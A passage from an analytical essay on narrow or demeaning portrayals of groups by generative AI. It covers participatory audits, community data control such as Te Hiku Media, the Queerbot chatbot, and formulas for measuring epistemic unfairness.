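The stories about women are no more varied than before, even though women have gone from a fifth of the scientists to half and now run the laboratory almost as often as men do. The last row measures how concentrated the plots are. The developer squares each plot's share and adds the squares, treating "something else" as one plot, so a higher figure means less variety. The rise from 41% to 47% for women could easily be chance, because the first version had only 80 stories about them, but the gap between 47% for women and 19% for men is unlikely to be. Men in these stories stumble on discoveries, fall out with rivals and make mistakes, while women mostly prove that they deserve to be there.

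The change should therefore fail. If the software picks the scientist's sex first, the model may keep adding characters who doubt her whenever she is a woman. The developer could instead have the software pick the plot at random and then the person, which should give women and men the same mix of plots as long as the model follows the plan. Raters would still need to read the new stories, because the doubters could return as a subplot in a story about an accidental discovery.

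The second attempt also has to handle requests where a wider range would be a mistake. A story about the first people to walk on the Moon should still be about two American men. A teacher who asks for a story about a woman overcoming prejudice in a 1950s laboratory should still get one. Raters should find the writing no worse than before. The chance that two stories share a plot should fall for stories about women without rising for stories about men, because a developer could also close the gap by making the men's stories equally repetitive.

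## Giving the people described a say

The developer of the school story tool could improve its stories about women scientists without consulting any. The developer would choose the new plots, judge which old ones were demeaning and decide when the range was wide enough. Pupils might get much better stories. But women scientists would have no more influence than before over how the tool portrays them, so what Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation would continue.

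A story's quality doesn't depend on who chose it, and a well-informed developer might prevent most of the misunderstandings that marginalisation causes. But a developer can't add a plot that nobody has mentioned, and without a say, the people described would have no way to object if the next version dropped the improvements.

### What a developer could hand over

Kay and colleagues propose several ways to give affected groups more influence. They designed the tests among them to find testimonial injustice, but the same tests could look for narrow stories. An organisation could proceed as follows:

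1. Ask members of the group which common stories discredit or misdescribe them, before anyone designs a test.
2. Turn those stories into prompts, collect many outputs, and ask members which outputs are harmful and how serious the harm is.
3. Search the training data for the same stories to find out which websites they come from, and have members check what the search finds.
4. Obtain writing, pictures or recordings from the group with its consent and leave it in control of them, perhaps through a public trust.
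5. Use the model to help people find words for their experience, for example by showing them accounts that others have agreed to share.

In most of the audits described so far, researchers decided what to look for. Even Ghosal and colleagues, who used LGBTQ+ raters, asked them only how queer each character seemed. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that participatory methods are little used in the AI industry, and that such methods may not work with developers who are determined not to learn.

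### Letting people name the fault

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, tried something close to the first two steps with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Each person attended two 90-minute discussions with others from the same country. Between the discussions, participants suggested prompts for testing image generators, and the researchers used these suggestions to write 120 prompts. In the second discussion, participants looked at four pictures for each of four or five prompts and explained what the generators had got right and wrong.

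Some pictures missed the subject entirely. A request for "Heer Ranjha", a love story from rural Punjab, produced a man who looked like a king and left out Heer, its heroine. In other cases a more powerful culture replaced the one requested. Pictures of Bangladeshi Language Day contained Hindi text. Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, but a request for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced an upper-caste celebration. A Pakistani participant who asked for a day in Peshawar had hoped to see markets, frescos and old woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws".

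An outsider would probably have accepted several of these pictures. Someone who can read neither Hindi nor Bengali won't notice the wrong script, and Peshawar presumably has dusty streets. A Dalit academic in the study also named what was missing from the pictures of Dalit life, such as songs, dances and everyday acts that make a difference. Another participant feared that without better portrayals "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". This fear is close to what Fazelpour and Magnani call aspirational harm, though the study didn't measure that harm.

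Qadri and colleagues used too few pictures to estimate how often the generators fail in these ways. All the participants spoke English, and 17 of them were academic researchers. The research team, who all worked at Google, chose which pictures to show, so they describe the study as community-centred, not participatory.

Once people have identified a fault, a program can count how often it occurs. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) repeated on a larger scale a study by Mack and colleagues, in which a focus group assessed generated pictures of disability. Nearly every picture of "a person with a disability" included a wheelchair. Pictures of people with a chronic illness often showed them in hospital beds with their faces covered. The paper also describes how to instruct a generator to leave out wheelchairs and emphasise faces. If a developer applied that instruction to every request,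 wheelchair users would disappear from the pictures, so disabled people need a say in how faults are corrected as well as in identifying them.

Later studies have run broader tests. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) examined disability stereotypes in 17 image generators. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and Zavolokina, 2026) compared pictures generated from a general request about disability with pictures generated from requests about particular disabilities, and used both people and software to judge how positive or negative they were. Larger tests like these make the results more reliable, but someone still has to decide which results matter.

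### Keeping control of the recordings

People who judge a finished system usually have no control over the data behind it. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controls its own data. The broadcaster belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ (2024), the national broadcaster, and one of its main aims is to revive the Māori language. It built its speech tools only from material contributed with full consent. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* describes an archive of about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, recorded over more than 30 years. Contributors keep ownership of their data, and a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, forbids using the tools for discrimination. The licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations, according to the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU.

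*Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about the broadcaster, explains that these terms respond to a long history of outsiders using Indigenous knowledge without consent, payment or recognition. RNZ has published similar conditions for access to old broadcast recordings. They forbid anyone to profit from the access or to reuse the material in ways the parties haven't agreed to, and they require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use. The review is important because consent to a recording doesn't by itself give anyone a say in how good the resulting tool is.

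Te Hiku's tools transcribe Māori, turn text into speech and give feedback on pronunciation. Scoop (2024) reported that they were 92% accurate, though a single figure for three different tasks is hard to interpret. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said that OpenAI's and Google's tools pronounced Māori so badly that no proficient speakers could have been involved. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku is now working on Papa Reo, a seven-year, government-funded project to help smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools while keeping control of their data.

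This is good evidence that a community can own and run useful AI, but it concerns speech. Even a perfect tool for transcribing Māori doesn't widen the range of stories a chatbot tells about Māori people. At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours of speech is about nine million words, far too few to train a general text generator from scratch. A community could use an archive of that size to adapt an existing model, or let a chatbot search it for answers, but the community would still depend on a company's model for everything else.

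### Finding words for one's own life

Researchers in Taiwan worked with LGBTQ+ people there to build a chatbot that searches material chosen by the people it serves (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*). Same-sex couples can marry in Taiwan, but LGBTQ+ people still face a good deal of hostility online. The researchers wanted to support "hermeneutical autonomy", people's ability to choose and use the concepts that make sense of their own experience.

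They began by interviewing ten people in their early twenties. One woman had noticed her feelings for other girls at primary school but had no word for them until she found lesbian communities online. Eight of the ten looked through the comments on hostile posts for somebody who had already answered. An asexual participant said such answers hardly existed outside asexual people's own communities, and that arguing with strangers was like giving them "free lessons". The participants could mostly find the concepts they needed somewhere, but often not in the places where others were misdescribing them.

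Eight people, two of them former interviewees, then helped design the chatbot, Queerbot. It searches a library that includes books, films, community groups and personal writing recommended by participants. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then uses the results to write an answer. Users can ask for comfort, discuss a post or get help with a reply. They can also see and correct a list of the system's assumptions about them.

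Eleven new people tried Queerbot in small groups. Several preferred its longer descriptions of them to labels such as "bisexual". One participant had described an unpleasant encounter without using the word "misogyny", and found it useful when the chatbot supplied the term. Another was reassured to learn that someone had already taken the path he wanted, the kind of practical knowledge Appadurai emphasises. A third found the chatbot's comfort "a little hollow compared to real people".

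The reactions are encouraging, but they come from a few people after one session of about 100 minutes. The researchers didn't compare Queerbot with an ordinary chatbot, which might also have suggested "misogyny". They also didn't test whether other people understood the participants better from the replies Queerbot helped them write. A follow-up study could show strangers replies written with and without Queerbot and ask what they think each writer meant.

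### Measuring who gets to understand

Two papers from 2026 try to express epistemic harms as numbers. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, consider online advertisements, which can teach people concepts they need, such as the symptoms of an illness. For each user x, let dₓ be 1 if the platform shows the advertisement and 0 if it doesn't, and let ρₓ be the probability that the user would understand it. A platform is "hermeneutically fair" to two groups if it shows the advertisement to the same proportion of each, and if this score is also the same for both:

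Σ dₓρₓ / Σ ρₓ

The score is the share of a group's potential understanding that the platform reaches. Suppose an advertisement explains how to report harassment at work. Each group has two people, one with a 90% chance of understanding it and one with a 10% chance. The platform shows it only to the person with the 90% chance in group A and the person with the 10% chance in group B. Half of each group has seen it, but group A scores 0.9 and group B scores 0.1.

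This condition has a serious gap. If the platform shows the advertisement to everyone, both groups score 1, even if everybody in one group understands it and hardly anybody in the other does. A separate formula, for the cost to each user, does take failed understanding into account:

cost = [−θρₓ + ω(1 − ρₓ)]dₓ + ξ(1 − dₓ)

Here θ is the benefit of understanding the advertisement, ω is the harm of seeing it without understanding, and ξ is the harm of not seeing it. Suppose θ and ω are both 1 and ξ is 0.5. Showing the advertisement then has an expected net harm of −0.8 (a benefit) for a person with a 90% chance of understanding it, and 0.8 for a person with a 10% chance. Not showing it has a harm of 0.5 for either person. A platform that minimised net harm would therefore hide the advertisement from the second person, who may need the concept most. It would be better to ask people like her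 what they found unclear, and then rewrite the advertisement.

In the researchers' simulations, imposing any one of the fairness conditions reduced the value the platform was trying to maximise by at most about 2%. Without these conditions, the gap in exposure between the groups exceeded ten percentage points in some cases. However, the researchers chose the probabilities that people would understand the advertisement. To measure these, they suggest asking people to apply the advertisement to a situation and to explain it in their own words. The same test would work for a chatbot's explanations, and would be more informative than counting how many people had seen them.

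Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, start from the difference between an ideal condition, I*, and the actual one, I:

Δ = |I* − I|

If a witness is reliable 90% of the time and a system treats her as reliable 60% of the time, her deficit is 0.3. They then use measures of economic inequality to examine how such goods as credibility and attention are distributed. One is the Gini index, where νᵢ is the amount that person i has, N is the number of people and ν̄ is the average:

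G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |νᵢ − νⱼ| / (2N²ν̄)

Suppose four women and four men write equally good posts on a professional network. If each gets 10 units of attention, the index is 0. If one woman and one man get 40 each and the others get nothing, women and men still have the same average, but the index is 0.75. Comparing only these averages would not reveal the concentration.

The index could also compare the range of stories told about different groups. In the invented results for the school story tool, stories about women were as varied as roughly 2.1 equally common plots, and stories about men as roughly 5.1, which gives an index of 0.21. The index would fall to zero if the men's stories became as repetitive as the women's. Measuring each group's deficit from an ideal would avoid this problem, but somebody would first have to decide what range of stories about women scientists is ideal, and the people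 described should help decide.

### Who speaks, and at what cost

Members of a group notice different things. In the South Asian study, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained more forcefully than Indians that India stood for the whole region. Participants from an oppressed caste described the demeaning pictures of Dalit life in detail, while other Indians did not identify them. A panel of upper-caste Indians might therefore have approved pictures that a Dalit panel would have rejected. Separate panels would help, but Dalits also disagree with one another, and any group small enough to agree about everything would be too small to represent many people. An organisation should publish who took part, and report serious objections even when only one person raised them.

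Participation is also work. Qadri and colleagues paid each participant the equivalent of $300 for two discussions and a survey. The Taiwanese participants received about $10 for a session of roughly 100 minutes. Some groups constantly have to explain themselves without pay, which Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi list as an injustice called "epistemic exploitation". A company that asks the same few disabled people to check every new model could add to this burden, even with good intentions. It should pay them as it pays other expert advisers and ask only what earlier panels haven't answered.

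Payment doesn't give participants power. The South Asian participants could criticise the image generators, but the study gave them no authority over the products. Te Hiku, by contrast, can refuse a partner that won't accept its licence. A developer that wants to give a panel more than an advisory role could commit in writing, before the panel meets, to delay a release if the panel finds certain faults. Without some such commitment, the developer can ignore inconvenient findings.

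A panel with real power could create another problem if it approves one account of its group and the developer then gives that account to everyone. The Dalit academic objected to clichéd pictures partly because they left out the "dynamic aspect of Dalit identity", and an official picture of proud Dalit dancers could also become a cliché. In the Taiwan study, Chen and colleagues recognise that Queerbot's library may favour common experiences and make others less visible.

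Developers of a Māori AI voice at the University of Waikato have tried to avoid a single standard form of the language. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes how they recorded a respected local speaker reading thousands of sentences and made a voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026), Dr Keegan, who works on the project, argues that much of the language's richness lies in its dialects. A panel advising on stories could likewise add accounts from different parts of the group without having to agree on the best one.

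Some people would prefer to be left out. One Pakistani participant in the South Asian study doubted that AI could ever represent people fairly, because so much media already exists, and wondered whether it was "better to just opt out". An Indian participant worried that if generators learned to imitate *kalamkari*, a traditional textile art, mass-produced copies could push its artists further into obscurity. If a generator's pictures contain no kalamkari, an auditor can't tell from them whether the developer has neglected these artists or respected their wishes.

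One person's consent may not be enough, either. The Spinoff quotes a Māori speaker who calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because information about a family or tribe belongs to all of it. A grandmother's story about her relatives, for example, may not be hers alone to give away. A group that opts out can withhold its own recordings but not the photographs that tourists have already taken, so the system will still describe the group, using only material from outsiders.

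### Labels, audits and support for human work

Few communities have the money or access to test a commercial model on their own, so they need help from other institutions. Disclosure is probably the easiest kind of help to provide, but most of it does little to fix narrow stories. A watermark, for example, is a signal in a file showing that AI produced it. Kay and colleagues point out that people can use it to learn where something came from, but not whether to believe it. AI output can be true, and lies written by people have no watermark. A label also wouldn't change the depiction of the Iranian schoolgirls in hijabs, and warnings didn't protect the people who used biased writing assistants.

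Showing users how a system had rewritten their request would be more useful. Anyone who asked for the schoolgirls could then see the added hijabs and delete them. This would help only people who noticed the addition and cared about it, but it would also give outside researchers evidence they now have to get through programming interfaces.

An independent audit can find patterns that no single user would see. Developers could help by keeping old versions of their models available to auditors for comparison. The people described should help choose the tests, because an independent auditor may know no more about Dalit life than the developer does.

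Advertising regulation offers a partial precedent. In their paper on advertising, Quaresmini and colleagues mention that Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned a Volkswagen advertisement that placed men and women in stereotyped roles. The regulator could act because the stereotype was visible in a single advertisement. Most of the stories about gay men's holidays would pass if reviewed one at a time, so a rule for generative AI would have to require evidence about many outputs and specify which groups and requests an auditor must compare.

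Governments can support human-made culture without any AI company's cooperation. Te Hiku, which has existed since 1990, has an archive to build on because people spent decades making radio in Māori. Money for local broadcasters, writers and publishers gives audiences new stories straight away, and gives communities material that they can license or withhold. It also gives researchers recent human work to compare with a model's output. Funding has its own biases, because a ministry may prefer stories that flatter the country. Nor will funding change what a chatbot tells someone who never looks elsewhere, unless the chatbot searches for the funded work or its developer gets permission to train on it.
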